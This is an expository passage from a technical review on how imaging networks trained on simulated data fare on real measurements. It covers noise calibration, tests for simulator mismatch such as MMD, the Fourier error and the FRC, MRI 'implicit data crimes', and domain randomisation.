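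In the second series, each training set had its own random combination of defocus, astigmatism, coma and spherical aberration. Of 4,096 networks, 3,089 reached the target loss of 0.05. The team tested each of these on up to 32 other random combinations, in 72,864 evaluations overall. Performance declined smoothly as overlap fell or as the test images carried less information than the training images. The networks did about as well as on data like their training data when overlap was close to 1 and the amount of information was similar. Some did better than that when the test images carried much more information.

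About a quarter of the networks missed the target and were left out of this analysis, so the smooth trend describes only networks that had learned their task fairly well. The missing networks probably came disproportionately from conditions near focus, because training was harder with less information.

Rangel DaCosta and Scott trained the remaining 4,608 networks on particles with different crystal structures and chemical elements, and weighted the transfer function by the frequencies that each structure produces. Performance no longer varied smoothly or consistently with the two measures, ε and σ, even when they controlled for chemistry. A description of the instrument can therefore be used to predict the effect of changing the instrument, but it is little help in predicting what happens when the objects change.

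All the test images came from the same simulator as the training images, so the study measures sensitivity to a known shift in a few lens settings. The full gap between synthetic and experimental images may also include faults that the simulator doesn't model. Rangel DaCosta and Scott expect that detector blur, vibration and specimen drift could be added to the formula as further factors, though they note that the detector's response is harder to measure than to simulate. Calculating σ for a real experiment also requires knowing the microscope's actual aberrations, and even defocus is difficult to measure precisely.

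The decline may not be as gentle in ptychography, because the network has to recover the right values at every point. Segmentation only has to locate the particles, which can remain recognisable when their contrast changes.

### Gaussian noise and real photographs

A photographer can record the same scene with a lot of noise and with little, and the low-noise picture then serves as a nearly known answer for a test on real measurements. In *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, Plötz and Roth (2017) recorded such pairs for 50 scenes with four cameras. They took each noisy picture at a high ISO setting, which amplifies a weak signal, and each low-noise reference at a low ISO setting with a longer exposure. They then corrected the references for small camera movements and changes in brightness or lighting.

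At the time, researchers usually trained and tested denoisers on clean images with added Gaussian noise of the same strength at every pixel. On such images, several newer methods had appeared to beat BM3D, a classical algorithm from 2007 that groups similar patches and filters them together. On the real raw images, BM3D averaged 46.6 decibels, compared with 45.0 for the learned method TNRD and 42.7 for a neural network called MLP. A gain of 3 decibels roughly halves the mean squared error. *RENOIR* (2014), which introduced an earlier dataset, also reports that BM3D beat denoisers trained on Gaussian noise with every camera tested.

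The MLP scored poorly partly because its training noise was too strong. The available versions were trained on noise with a standard deviation of 10, 25 or 35 on a scale of 0 to 255, while the noise in the real images averaged about 2.7. Noise strength does not explain TNRD's poor score, because Plötz and Roth trained it on ten noise levels that covered the realistic range.

Real noise also varies with brightness. Suppose a pixel collects a Poisson-distributed number of electrons with mean n, and the camera multiplies the count by a gain K. The pixel's mean value is μ = K · n, and the variance is K² · n = K · μ. The electronics add further noise that does not depend on the light, which gives

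variance = a · μ + b

The noise variance of a pixel with value x is ax + b, where a is the gain and b is the variance of the noise from the electronics. With a = 0.001 and b = 0.00001, a pixel of value 0.5 has a noise standard deviation of 0.023, or about 5% of its value. A dark pixel of value 0.005 has a standard deviation of 0.0039, or 77% of its value. A denoiser trained for one constant noise level will smooth too much in the shadows or too little in the highlights.

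Plötz and Roth also transformed the images so that the noise had roughly the same strength at all brightness levels. BM3D then averaged 47.1 decibels, and the two learned methods, the MLP and TNRD, each averaged 45.7. The transformation removed most of the MLP's disadvantage but little of TNRD's, so brightness-dependent noise does not fully explain why the learned methods performed worse than BM3D.

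### Calibrating the noise

In very dark scenes, the two-term formula leaves out too much. Wei, Fu and colleagues (2020), in *A Physics-based Noise Formation Model for Extreme Low-light Raw Denoising*, modelled the recorded noise as

N = K · N_photon + N_read + N_row + N_round

The terms are photon noise, noise from reading out each pixel, an offset shared by every pixel in a row, and the error from rounding to whole digital values. Calibration measures the parameters on the camera itself:

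1. Photograph a plain, evenly lit white surface at several brightness levels, with two frames at each level. Half the variance of the difference between the two frames is the noise variance.
2. Plot variance against mean brightness and fit a straight line. Its slope gives the gain K.
3. Cap the lens and record frames in a dark room with the shortest exposure. The average of each row gives the row noise.
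4. Subtract the row averages and fit a distribution to the remainder, the read noise. Wei and colleagues found more extreme values than a normal distribution allows, so they used one with longer tails.
5. Repeat at several ISO settings and fit how the noise terms rise with the gain. The simulation can then draw combinations that the camera really produces.

To make the training pairs, Wei and colleagues divided the brightness of clean photographs by 100 to 300, added the simulated noise, and multiplied the result by the same factor. They trained the same network design with increasingly complete noise models and tested it on real Sony photographs. The scores are in decibels, for scenes 100 and 300 times too dark:

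| Training noise or method | 100 times | 300 times |
|---|---|---|
| BM3D, no training | 32.9 | 28.9 |
| Gaussian noise of constant strength | 36.1 | 31.0 |
| Gaussian noise that varies with brightness | 37.1 | 31.9 |
| Poisson photon noise and Gaussian read noise | 38.3 | 33.4 |
| Poisson photon noise and long-tailed read noise | 39.1 | 35.7 |
| The same, with row noise and rounding | 39.3 | 36.3 |
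| Real pairs of noisy and clean photographs | 38.6 | 36.3 |

Training with the complete noise model matched training on real pairs. Modeling the long tails made the largest difference in the darkest scenes, at 2.3 decibels. Modeling row noise and rounding together added only 0.6 decibels, but without the row term the output kept visible horizontal bands. Even the network trained on constant Gaussian noise beat BM3D here, so the 2017 result does not hold for every network and every level of light.

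On a Nikon and two Canon cameras, networks trained with calibrated noise generally had lower errors than a network trained on real pairs from the Sony. This resembles the ptychography result, in which real data from one instrument transferred poorly to another. However, in three of the four tests on the Canons, the simpler brightness-dependent Gaussian model scored up to 0.3 decibels higher than the detailed noise model.

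Calibration can go wrong when a camera processes its supposedly raw data. Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, found that the iPhone 11 Pro smooths uniform areas even in raw files. Pictures of a blank surface therefore contained much less noise than pictures of textured scenes taken with the same settings, and the fitted noise levelled off at high ISO settings where it should have kept rising. The manufacturer's noise profiles had the same fault. Bhatt and Kaiser corrected the slope a with photographs of textured scenes, fitting a = k · ISO^m at two middle ISO settings and extending the curve to the others.

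They checked the result with a fixed denoiser trained on data from other cameras. It scored 25.9 decibels on real noise from the phone's main camera. Compared with that score, it scored 5.3 decibels higher on noise simulated from the manufacturer's profile and 1.9 decibels higher on the corrected noise. The correction reduced the gap by 64%, but the simulated noise was still easier to remove than the real noise. For a professional Sony camera, the gap hardly changed, from 1.36 to 1.31 decibels, because the existing profile was already accurate.

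This test measures how realistic the noise is without training anything on it. *Parametric Gaussian Noise Mixer (PGNM)* (2026) describes a more direct comparison, in which the same denoiser is trained separately on real pairs and on pairs from each noise generator, with the same starting weights and image order each time.

### Real-photograph denoising in 2025 and 2026

Learned denoisers now beat BM3D on real photographs. In *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind*, Mohammadi, Honari and colleagues (2026) compared methods on raw smartphone images. BM3D scored 47.0 decibels, and NAFNet, a network trained on real pairs, scored 51.6. The denoiser from *YOND* (2025), which trains only on synthetic data, scored 50.2. It needs no calibration because it estimates the noise level from each new image.

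Very low light remains harder, partly because of errors in the black level, the value that a pixel records in complete darkness. Software subtracts this value before brightening the image. If the value is wrong by 0.0005 of the full range and the software then brightens the image by a factor of 200, the error grows to 0.1 of the full range. Differences in this error between the colour channels turn dark areas purple. *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021), an extended version of the 2020 work by Wei and colleagues, adds such an offset to the read noise as a colour bias.

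Mohammadi and colleagues found that adding random offsets to the training noise lowered the score of a network trained without calibration from 40.8 to 40.2 decibels on Nikon photographs 200 times too dark. They then trained a separate network to estimate the offset from the whole image and subtract it before denoising, which raised the score to 42.8. The estimate requires a large area of the image because, in a small patch, a dark surface with an offset looks the same as a slightly brighter one. When they processed the image in patches of 256 × 256 pixels, the score dropped to 37.5.

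Calibration still gives the best results for a known camera. On equally dark Sony photographs, the best camera-specific method scored 45.1 decibels, against 43.9 for the method of Mohammadi and colleagues. Five methods built for the Sony scored only 39.1 to 39.9 decibels on the Nikon, although they also lacked their usual dark-frame correction there.

Real training pairs can also contain instrument errors. Mohammadi and colleagues found a purple tint in the clean references of SIDD, a widely used set of smartphone photographs. Its creators had averaged many noisy frames, but before averaging they subtracted the black level and clipped negative values to zero. For a black pixel, this removes the negative half of the noise and raises the average by about 0.4 standard deviations. Averaging before clipping largely removed the tint. A network trained on the original references reproduced the purple,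 while the same design trained on the corrected references did not.

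## Detecting the gap

A laboratory that has only real measurements can only compare them with the synthetic inputs used to train the network. If it also has a forward model, it can simulate a measurement from the network's output and compare it with the real one. If it has a trusted image of the same specimen, it can compare the output directly with that image.

### Comparing synthetic and real measurements

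The easiest test is to compute statistics such as histograms of pixel values and average power spectra for both the synthetic and the real measurements, and plot them together. This does not require a trained network. In ptychography, the average intensity at each distance from the centre of the diffraction pattern can replace the power spectrum, because that distance corresponds to spatial frequency in the exit wave. *Simulation-Based Inference* (2025), a practical guide, recommends checks of this kind before training but warns that they may miss higher-order discrepancies.

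*Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (Pierre, Régaldo-Saint Blancard and colleagues, 2025) shows how a real measurement can match the simulations on each of two statistics separately but not on both together. If bright patterns in the simulation are always wide and faint ones always narrow, a real pattern that is bright and narrow falls inside both the brightness and width histograms, although the simulator never produces that combination.

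A classifier can find differences between synthetic and real measurements without being told what to look for. A classifier two-sample test labels each measurement as synthetic or real, trains a classifier on part of the data and measures its accuracy on the rest. If the two kinds are indistinguishable, the accuracy is about 50%. With 400 test measurements, chance alone moves it by about 2.5 percentage points, so 56% would suggest a difference. *Amortized Bayesian Mixture Models* (2025) uses five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. In ptychography, each scan should go entirely into the training set or the test set, because after a random split the classifier could succeed by recognising the specimen from overlapping patterns.

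The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the difference without training a classifier. It uses a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two measurements:

MMD² = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are independent synthetic measurements, and z and z′ are independent real ones. MMD² is zero if the two distributions are the same. A common kernel is exp(−distance²/2), with distance in units of a chosen width. If every synthetic measurement were 0 and every real one 1, MMD² would be 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.607 ≈ 0.79. If every real one were 3 instead, MMD² would be about 1.98, close to the maximum of 2.

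Detecting a gap with a distance measure requires a threshold. Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, compute a version of the MMD for held-out simulations and set the threshold so that only a chosen fraction of them, such as 5%, exceed it. In one experiment, they replaced some of the data with outliers and corrected the network's input only when the MMD exceeded the threshold. Moderately distant outliers often went undetected, so they affected the final estimate. The error dropped suddenly once the outliers were far enough away for the test to detect them.

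Such tests become more sensitive with more data. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) tests fitted models with the same distance and reports that detection gets harder as the number of unknown parameters grows. This is a concern for imaging, where every pixel is an unknown.

### Harmless differences and hidden ones

A detectable difference between real and synthetic data may not harm the reconstruction. For example, a classifier could separate many real ptychography patterns from generated ones just because the real ones have higher photon counts, but the reconstruction network rescales brightness before processing them. Similarly, dead-leaves images and filtered white noise look very different, but Vong and colleagues found in 2026 that they worked about equally well as training objects.

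Comparing a network's internal summaries of simulated and real measurements, instead of their pixels, removes some irrelevant differences but can also remove the important one. Pierre and colleagues point out that the same real observation may lie outside the simulated range under one summary and inside it under another.

The opposite case, where the inputs match but the outputs are wrong, is more dangerous. Suppose a simulation uses a probe with half the real amplitude and objects with twice the real amplitude. The simulated diffraction patterns match the real ones exactly, so comparing inputs reveals no problem, but the network's outputs are twice as large as they should be. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a general result of this kind for classification. Without an assumption that links the two domains, more unlabelled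 data gives a more precise description of the inputs but cannot show how they relate to the correct labels.

### Tests for a misspecified simulator

Researchers have studied this problem closely in simulation-based inference, where they train networks on simulations to estimate a few unknown quantities, such as the infection rate in an epidemic. A simulator is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the process behind the real data.

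Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, test for this gap by estimating how probable the observed data is under the simulator. They train a second network on simulated data to estimate the probability density of a dataset. The p-value is the share of simulated datasets with a lower density than the real one, so a small value means the real data is unusual compared with the simulations.

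To check the method, they generated 1,000 artificial epidemics from a standard model, SIR, in which people are susceptible, infected or recovered. They then tested five simulators on each epidemic. They also fitted each simulator to data and measured how far its predictions lay from the observations:

| Simulator | Rejected at the 5% level | Squared prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| SIR (correct) | 3.6% | 0.163 |
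| Infection risk does not depend on the number infected | 42.0% | 0.085 |
| Nobody recovers | 41.9% | 0.128 |
| Immunity can be lost | 3.7% | 0.120 |
| Infection has an incubation period | 35.1% | 0.912 |

The test missed each wrong simulator in most trials. One of these misses is understandable, because a model in which people lose immunity very slowly is almost the same as SIR. The prediction errors were misleading, because a simulator with the wrong mechanism of infection had the lowest error, about half that of the correct one. Choosing by this criterion would never have selected the correct model. Chatha and colleagues suggest that it favours simple models whose predictions vary little.

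They also applied the test to a 1971 influenza outbreak on the island of Tristan da Cunha, in which 92 of 284 islanders fell ill twice. After correction for multiple tests, it rejected none of seven simulators at the 5% level, not even one in which nobody can catch the disease twice. Comparing the simulators with each other worked better, as the ratios of their estimated probabilities gave strong evidence for five of them over the one without reinfection. A laboratory with two candidate generators may therefore learn more by comparing their fit than by testing each alone.

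Pierre and colleagues had only one real observation, a map of more than 100,000 galaxies, but they found two signs that their simulator was inadequate. First, the network gave biased estimates on test data from two alternative simulators. Second, networks that had performed equally well in validation gave clearly different answers for the real galaxies. Both checks would be easy to use in imaging. However, agreement between networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because networks trained on the same data can share its errors, as the similar outputs in Nguyen and colleagues' study suggest.

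Other tests check for particular faults. *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference* (2024) uses 300 tests for local distortions and three for distortions spread across the data. At the 5% level, 303 tests would raise about 15 false alarms on average even with a perfect simulator, so the method combines their results into one overall p-value.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

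Another approach is to estimate how often a classifier is wrong on new, unlabelled data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes importance weighting, which reuses labelled data but gives more weight to the kinds of examples that are more common in the new data. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of bright images and 20% of dark ones. If 90% of the labelled images are bright and the rest are dark, its average error on them is 3.8%. If half of the new images are dark, the weighted estimate is 11%.

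The estimate is correct only if dark images are as hard in the new data as in the old. Most such methods assume that the relation between inputs and correct answers does not change. For an inverse problem, p(x | y), the distribution of objects x given a measurement y, must be the same in the simulation and the laboratory. By Bayes' rule, this distribution depends on both the objects and the instrument, so a simulation that gets either wrong will generally violate the assumption.

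Recent results are mixed. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) reports a method that estimated detectors' error rates mostly to within 0.1 of the true values. That is accurate enough to detect a collapse in performance, but not to distinguish an error rate of 2% from one of 8%. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) tested estimators based on a model's confidence and on disagreement between models. Both could greatly overestimate accuracy on some real networks of linked data.

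Such failures are likely due in part to many estimators using only the outputs of the model under test. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a shift in the data amplifies the biases in these outputs. Its method also uses predictions from an external foundation model, a large general-purpose network, and it gave consistently better estimates. All these methods predict the accuracy of class labels, so they are of little direct use for checking the values in a reconstructed image.

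### The Fourier error

With a forward model, a laboratory can test each output against its own measurement. In ptychography, this means comparing the diffraction pattern predicted from the reconstructed object with the recorded one. Vong and colleagues (2026) use the normalised Fourier error, or R-factor:

R = Σ |√I_measured − √I_predicted| / Σ √I_measured

The sums cover every pixel of every pattern. A perfect prediction gives 0, and a prediction of no light at all gives 1.

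Photon noise keeps R above zero even for the correct object. The correct object gives an R of about 0.04 if every pixel has a mean of 100 photons, and about 0.22 if the mean is 4. R values from datasets of different brightness are therefore not directly comparable.

Strong pixels dominate the score. Suppose three pixels have root intensities of 10, 5 and 1, and the network's object predicts 10, 5 and 0. Then

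R = (0 + 0 + 1) / (10 + 5 + 1) = 0.0625

The weak signal has disappeared completely, but R is small. An object whose amplitudes are all 10% too high gives a larger R, 0.1, although it has lost no detail. R can therefore miss a loss of fine detail, which produces the weak signals far from the centre. Computing R separately at each distance from the centre helps reveal the loss, since the third pixel alone has an R of 1. However, at a mean of one photon per pixel, even the correct object gives an R of about 0.66, so the loss is harder to distinguish from noise.

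R can also be zero for the wrong object. Under uniform illumination, an object with two neighbouring pixels of values 1 and 2 gives the same diffraction pattern as one with values 2 and 1. Vong and colleagues encountered this ambiguity in 2025 when they trained a version of their network that did not require overlapping patches to agree. Each pattern then had two possible solutions, and averaging the patches mixed them, leaving visible scan lines in the images of IC2 and NCM.

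A wrong probe can escape detection in the same way. As the previous section showed, a network trained with the wrong probe may return the object O · P_real / P_train. Multiplying this by P_train gives the real exit wave, so the predicted pattern matches the measured one. The error appears only as a mismatch between neighbouring patches, which is a reason to compute R from the joined image instead of the separate patches.

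A high R can mean that the network's estimate is wrong or that the simulator cannot produce the data. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) makes the same point about failed posterior predictive checks, which also simulate new data from a network's estimates and compare it with the real observation. Passing such a check is not enough to validate either the estimate or the simulator. In ptychography, a conventional algorithm can help identify the cause of a high R. If it reaches a much lower R with the same forward model and probe, the network is at fault. If it does not, the forward model is the most likely cause.

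### Fourier ring correlation

A reference reconstruction allows a direct comparison of images. The Fourier ring correlation (FRC) takes the Fourier transforms F₁ and F₂ of the output and the reference, and compares them on a ring of points that share the same spatial frequency ν:

FRC(ν) = |Σ F₁F₂*| / √(Σ|F₁|² · Σ|F₂|²)

The star marks the complex conjugate, and the sums run over the points on the ring. The result is 1 if the two transforms are proportional on that ring and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

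Vong and colleagues chose this measure in 2025 partly because it suits complex-valued images and is relatively insensitive to scale. Before computing it, they align the two images to a fraction of a pixel, subtract any phase ramp and fade out the edges. The alignment and ramp subtraction are necessary for a fair comparison, but they also hide any instrument error that only shifts the image or adds a single phase ramp.

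Because the FRC is insensitive to scale, it can miss some of the network's errors. If the network multiplies every value on a ring by the same gain g, then F₁ = gF₂, and g cancels from the formula. Halving an image's contrast multiplies every frequency except the constant background by 0.5, so the FRC stays at 1. It also stays at 1 if the network blurs the image equally in all directions, provided there is no noise and no frequency disappears entirely. If the network outputs a small phase delay at half its true value, the FRC barely changes.

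Noise lowers the FRC but does not help it detect the damping. Take the earlier example of a high frequency where the specimen has a power of 4 and the noise a power of 1, and assume a perfect reference. The spectral ratio, the power of the output divided by that of the reference, gives very different results from the FRC:

| Output at this frequency | Spectral ratio | FRC |
|---|---|---|
| Best gain, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.89 |
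| Gain learned from objects that are too smooth, 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| Raw measurement | 1.25 | 0.89 |
| Invented texture with the correct power | 1 | near 0 |

The spectral ratio shows the lost detail, and the FRC shows the invented texture. The output with the lowest squared error here has a spectral ratio of 0.8, so a ratio of 1 is not the ideal for a noisy measurement. The raw measurement exceeds 1 only because it contains noise.

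### Contrast error

The simplest test of contrast divides the difference between two regions in the output by the true difference. For the earlier slide with compressed contrast, this contrast ratio is 0.5, a contrast error of −50%. The slope of a line fitted to the output's values plotted against the reference's gives a similar measure for the whole image. Jung and colleagues reported such a slope for brain haemorrhages.

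A single contrast ratio can miss a halo. In the earlier example, the ink and the distant glass both have the correct values, so their ratio is also correct. Only a profile across the edge shows the bright rim. Comparing phase images first requires setting the average background phase to the same value in both, because absolute phase is arbitrary.

### Errors in the reference

Noise in the reference can lower the FRC. If the noise has a quarter of the power of the true detail, even a perfect output has an FRC of only 0.89. Noise can also raise the FRC when the network and the conventional algorithm use the same measurements, because the same noise may appear in both images. A reference from a second, independent scan avoids this shared noise.

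Assumptions that the network shares with the reference are harder to remove. For example, if a ptychography reference is distorted because its reconstruction treated the recorded scan positions as exact, a network that reproduces the distortion will score higher than one that avoids it.

Testing a network on a calibration specimen, such as a manufactured test pattern, requires no reference reconstruction because the specimen's structure is already known. However, the result may not apply to other specimens. In the brain imaging study by Gao and colleagues, a laboratory would have chosen the wrong network for real brains if it had tested only on the artificial object made of ellipsoids.

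### Test data that share the generator's errors

Most papers also report accuracy on synthetic test data, where the true object is known. This measures how well the network has learned the kind of data the generator produces. It cannot reveal that the generator leaves out a background or uses an unrealistic range of contrast, because the same generator made the training and test sets.

*Simulation-Based Inference and Unbinned Asimov Construction with Hybrid Neural Density Estimation* (2026) demonstrates the problem by deliberately altering a learned model of two physical processes, mixing 5% of each one's description into the other's. Artificial data drawn from the altered model agreed with its predictions, but data from the original simulator did not, and the difference changed the p-values used to judge whether a signal was present.

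The inverse crime is an older name for a related mistake, in which an algorithm is tested on simulated data that suits it and so looks better than it is. For example, researchers might use the same discrete model to simulate measurements and to reconstruct images from them. Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) showed in *Implicit data crimes* that a less obvious version affects research on magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), even when the images come from real patients.

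An MRI scanner records the Fourier transform of the body. Few public databases contain these raw measurements, but many contain finished images, so researchers often compute an image's Fourier transform and treat it as a raw measurement. They then delete part of it to imitate a faster scan and test whether an algorithm can restore the image. This test is flawed because the images have already been processed, both by the scanner and for the database.

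Scanners commonly use zero padding, which surrounds the recorded frequencies with zeros to produce an image with more pixels. When researchers recompute the frequencies from that image, all the genuine data lies near the centre, where typical fast-scan patterns take most of their samples. Shimron and colleagues kept 17% of the points, which corresponds to a scan six times faster. With twofold padding and sampling strongly concentrated at the centre, this retained 38% of the genuine data, so the scan was effectively only 2.6 times faster.

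To measure the effect, they started from raw knee scans, processed them in controlled ways, and trained and tested three algorithms separately on each version. The table shows how much the processing reduced the normalised root-mean-square error:

| Algorithm | Twofold zero padding | Strong JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | 26–34% | 39–67% |
| Dictionary learning | 37–42% | 15–36% |
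| Neural network | 38–41% | 36–44% |

These improvements are artificial. JPEG compression made the images visibly worse, but the error fell because the target image had been compressed in the same way and was easier to reproduce. In one example, compression at JPEG's default quality barely changed how the reconstructions looked but lowered the neural network's error by 30%. The bias also affected the two algorithms that are not neural networks, so it comes from the test data rather than from one kind of method.

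Shimron and colleagues then took networks trained on processed data and tested them on unprocessed scans, as a hospital would use the networks. The networks' images were blurrier and lost some fine detail in the meniscus, a part of the knee that matters for diagnosis. The network trained with twofold padding performed up to 47% worse on unpadded data than on padded data.

Shimron and colleagues accept that processed data is sometimes useful for comparing algorithms fairly, since all of them benefit from the processing. They object that papers also report absolute figures, such as how much faster a scan can be, which make honest results on raw data look uncompetitive. They recommend checking the Fourier data for padded margins, cropping them out and reporting every processing step. *Theoretical Bounds on Parallel Imaging Implicit Data Crimes* (Frenklak, Arefeen and Tamir, 2025) extends the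 analysis to datasets in which software has filled in missing raw data, and derives an upper bound on the reconstruction error for a given sampling pattern.

The same risk arises whenever a generator takes its objects from a library of processed images. Any smoothing or compression in those images carries over into both the training data and the synthetic test data, so only tests on unprocessed real measurements can reveal the problem.

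### Choosing a test

The entries below assume that the forward model's probe or the reference is itself correct, except where the test is meant to check it.

| Test | Needs | Lost detail | Altered contrast | Instrument error | Invented features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectra, histograms, classifier or MMD on inputs | Real measurements | No | No | If it changes the measurements noticeably | No |
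| Fourier error | Forward model and probe | Weakly; better ring by ring | Yes, especially overall scale | Unless a wrong object can compensate for it | If they change the pattern |
| FRC | Reference or calibration specimen | Only if noise or artefacts replace it | No | If it distorts structure | Yes |
| Spectral ratio | Reference or calibration specimen | Yes | Yes, if it affects the whole image | Wrong blur | Only as excess power |
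| Contrast error | Reference or calibration specimen | No | Yes | Wrong scale or background | No |

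## How varied the generated data should be

A laboratory that finds a gap can make its simulation more accurate or more varied. Domain randomisation takes the second route. It varies the simulator's settings so widely in training that real conditions should fall somewhere within the range. The laboratory then needs only limits for each setting instead of an exact value. The procedure has six steps:

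1. List the settings that are uncertain or change between experiments, such as focus, beam shape, background and photon count.
2. Give each setting a range and a probability distribution within it.
3. For every training example, draw a new object and a new value for each setting, and simulate the measurement.
4. Train the network on the measurements alone, without the settings as an extra input.
5. Test the network on real measurements.
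6. If the results are poor, adjust the ranges and train again.

*Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) expresses the method as a loss averaged over two independent random quantities. In the notation of image reconstruction, it is

loss = E_e E_x [ℓ(f(y(x, e)), x)]

Here x is the object, e the settings, y(x, e) the simulated measurement, f the network and ℓ the penalty for a wrong output. Since the correct answer x does not depend on e, minimising this loss pushes the network to ignore the settings.

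*Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) explains that data augmentation is similar but changes only the finished measurement. For example, software can brighten a finished diffraction pattern, but it has to rerun the forward model to find the pattern a different probe would give.

### Origin in robotics

Researchers usually trace the method to Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), who described it in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a network only on crude simulated pictures to locate a geometric object on a table from a single camera image. Each picture had random colours or patterns on every surface, random lighting, a slightly different camera position and up to ten distractor objects.

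The average error was about 1.5 centimetres on 480 real webcam images, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 centimetres on simulated ones. Randomisation did not eliminate this difference, but it did make the network useful. A robot using two of the trained detectors picked up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

The team then removed one kind of variation at a time and found that some kinds mattered more than others. Without distractors in training, the error on real scenes that contained them rose from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres. Fixing the camera position raised it to 2.4, and leaving out the added image noise made almost no difference. Performance also fell sharply when 10,000 training pictures shared fewer than 1,000 different sets of textures.

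### The cost of a wider range

The one-value example shows the downside of variety. As before, real objects have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation, or spread, of 0.1, and the noise is also 0.1. The table shows the effect of giving the generator a different spread, for typical objects and for an unusual feature with a true value of 0.9.

| Spread in training | Gain | Average output for the feature | Squared error on the feature | Squared error on typical objects |
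|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.1028 | 0.0068 |
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.0425 | 0.0050 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.0128 | 0.0068 |
| 0.4 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.0094 | 0.0089 |
| No network | 1 | 0.90 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

Widening the spread from 0.1 to 0.4 nearly restores the unusual feature but raises the error on typical objects from 0.0050 to 0.0089. At 0.4, the network does little more than return the raw measurement. A spread of 0.2 is a better compromise here. It gives a lower average error than 0.1 if more than about 6% of the features are as unusual as this one.

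For typical objects, halving the spread does as much harm as doubling it, but for the unusual feature halving is far worse. A laboratory unsure of the right spread should therefore choose one somewhat too wide.

Adding variety to the generated data raises the error on typical objects less when the measurements are less noisy. Widening the spread from 0.1 to 0.4 raises this error by only about 3.5% when the noise is 0.02, compared with 78% when the noise is 0.1.

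Varying the instrument has the opposite effect on the gain. Suppose the detector adds an unknown offset to each measurement, and the simulator draws it from a normal distribution with mean 0. The gain becomes

k = object variance / (object variance + offset variance + noise variance)

If all three standard deviations are 0.1, the gain falls from 0.5 to 0.33. When the real offset is 0.1, the error on typical objects falls from 0.0075 to 0.0067. When there is no real offset, the error rises from 0.0050 to 0.0056. The network treats the offset as additional noise because a single value contains no evidence of the offset's size.

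Randomisation works better when the setting can be inferred from the measurement. In low-light photography, random offsets alone lowered the denoising score, but estimating the offset from the whole image raised it. The shape of a diffraction pattern also contains information about the probe, which may be why training on four probes reduced accuracy so little.

### Choosing the ranges

A simulator still needs to be calibrated when its settings are randomised over wide ranges. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually build a simulator close to the real system and calibrate it first, so that the randomised versions cover the real variation. Even Tobin and colleagues placed the simulated camera by hand to match the real one. They then varied its position within a 10 × 5 × 10 centimetre box, its angle by up to 0.1 radians and its field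 of view by up to 5%. But they made the surface textures completely unrealistic, since texture does not affect an object's position.

Later methods adjust the ranges during training. *Robust Reinforcement Learning-based Autonomous Driving Agent for Simulation and Real World* (2020) describes two of them. One repeatedly changes the simulator's distributions until a robot behaves similarly in simulation and reality. The other, Automatic Domain Randomization, makes the simulated environments steadily harder.

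*The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), separates the difference between simulation and reality from the resulting difference in performance. It concludes that an exact copy of reality is neither achievable in practice nor necessary, because a robust system can tolerate some differences. For a reconstruction network, this means choosing the ranges of the generated data by how well the network performs on real measurements, for example by the Fourier error. The final test then needs a separate scan, because the ranges are already suited to the scan used to choose them.

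*Self-supervised learning of hologram reconstruction using physics consistency* tested randomised instrument settings on real holograms, which are the intensity patterns that light forms a short distance behind a specimen. It trained a version of GedankenNet on pairs of simulated holograms, with both distances drawn at random between 275 and 400 micrometres. The network then reconstructed real kidney tissue from pairs recorded at unknown distances between 300 and 400 micrometres. Its accuracy dropped when both holograms came from the same distance, because the pair then contained no more information than a single hologram.

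Another version was trained on wavelengths between 520 and 540 nanometres and gave stable results from 500 to 560. To handle the wider range of instrument settings, the team narrowed the training objects to transparent ones that only delay light and changed the network's design.

### Making objects with dead leaves

Objects need variety too, and procedural generation can supply it without a library of images. The dead-leaves procedure in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* works as follows:

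1. Start with a blank canvas.
2. Pick a point on it at random, with every position equally likely.
3. Draw a radius from an exponential distribution, and fit a circle, triangle or rectangle inside a circle of that radius.
4. Give the shape a random colour, or a refractive index for X-ray objects.
5. Paint the shape over whatever is already there.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the shapes cover the canvas.

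Each shape is simple, but the overlaps create sharp edges, corners and fragments of many sizes. The distribution of radii controls how much coarse and fine structure the image contains.

Achddou and colleagues replace the exponential distribution with a power law, in which the probability of a radius r is proportional to 1/r³ between a lower and an upper limit. Each time the radius range doubles, for example from 10–20 pixels to 20–40, there are a quarter as many shapes but their average area is four times larger, so each of these ranges contributes the same total area before overlaps. If both distributions have a mean radius of 10 pixels and no upper limit, the power law gives about 55 times as many shapes with radii above 100 pixels. The exponential distribution gives more very small shapes, because the power law with this mean has none below 5 pixels.

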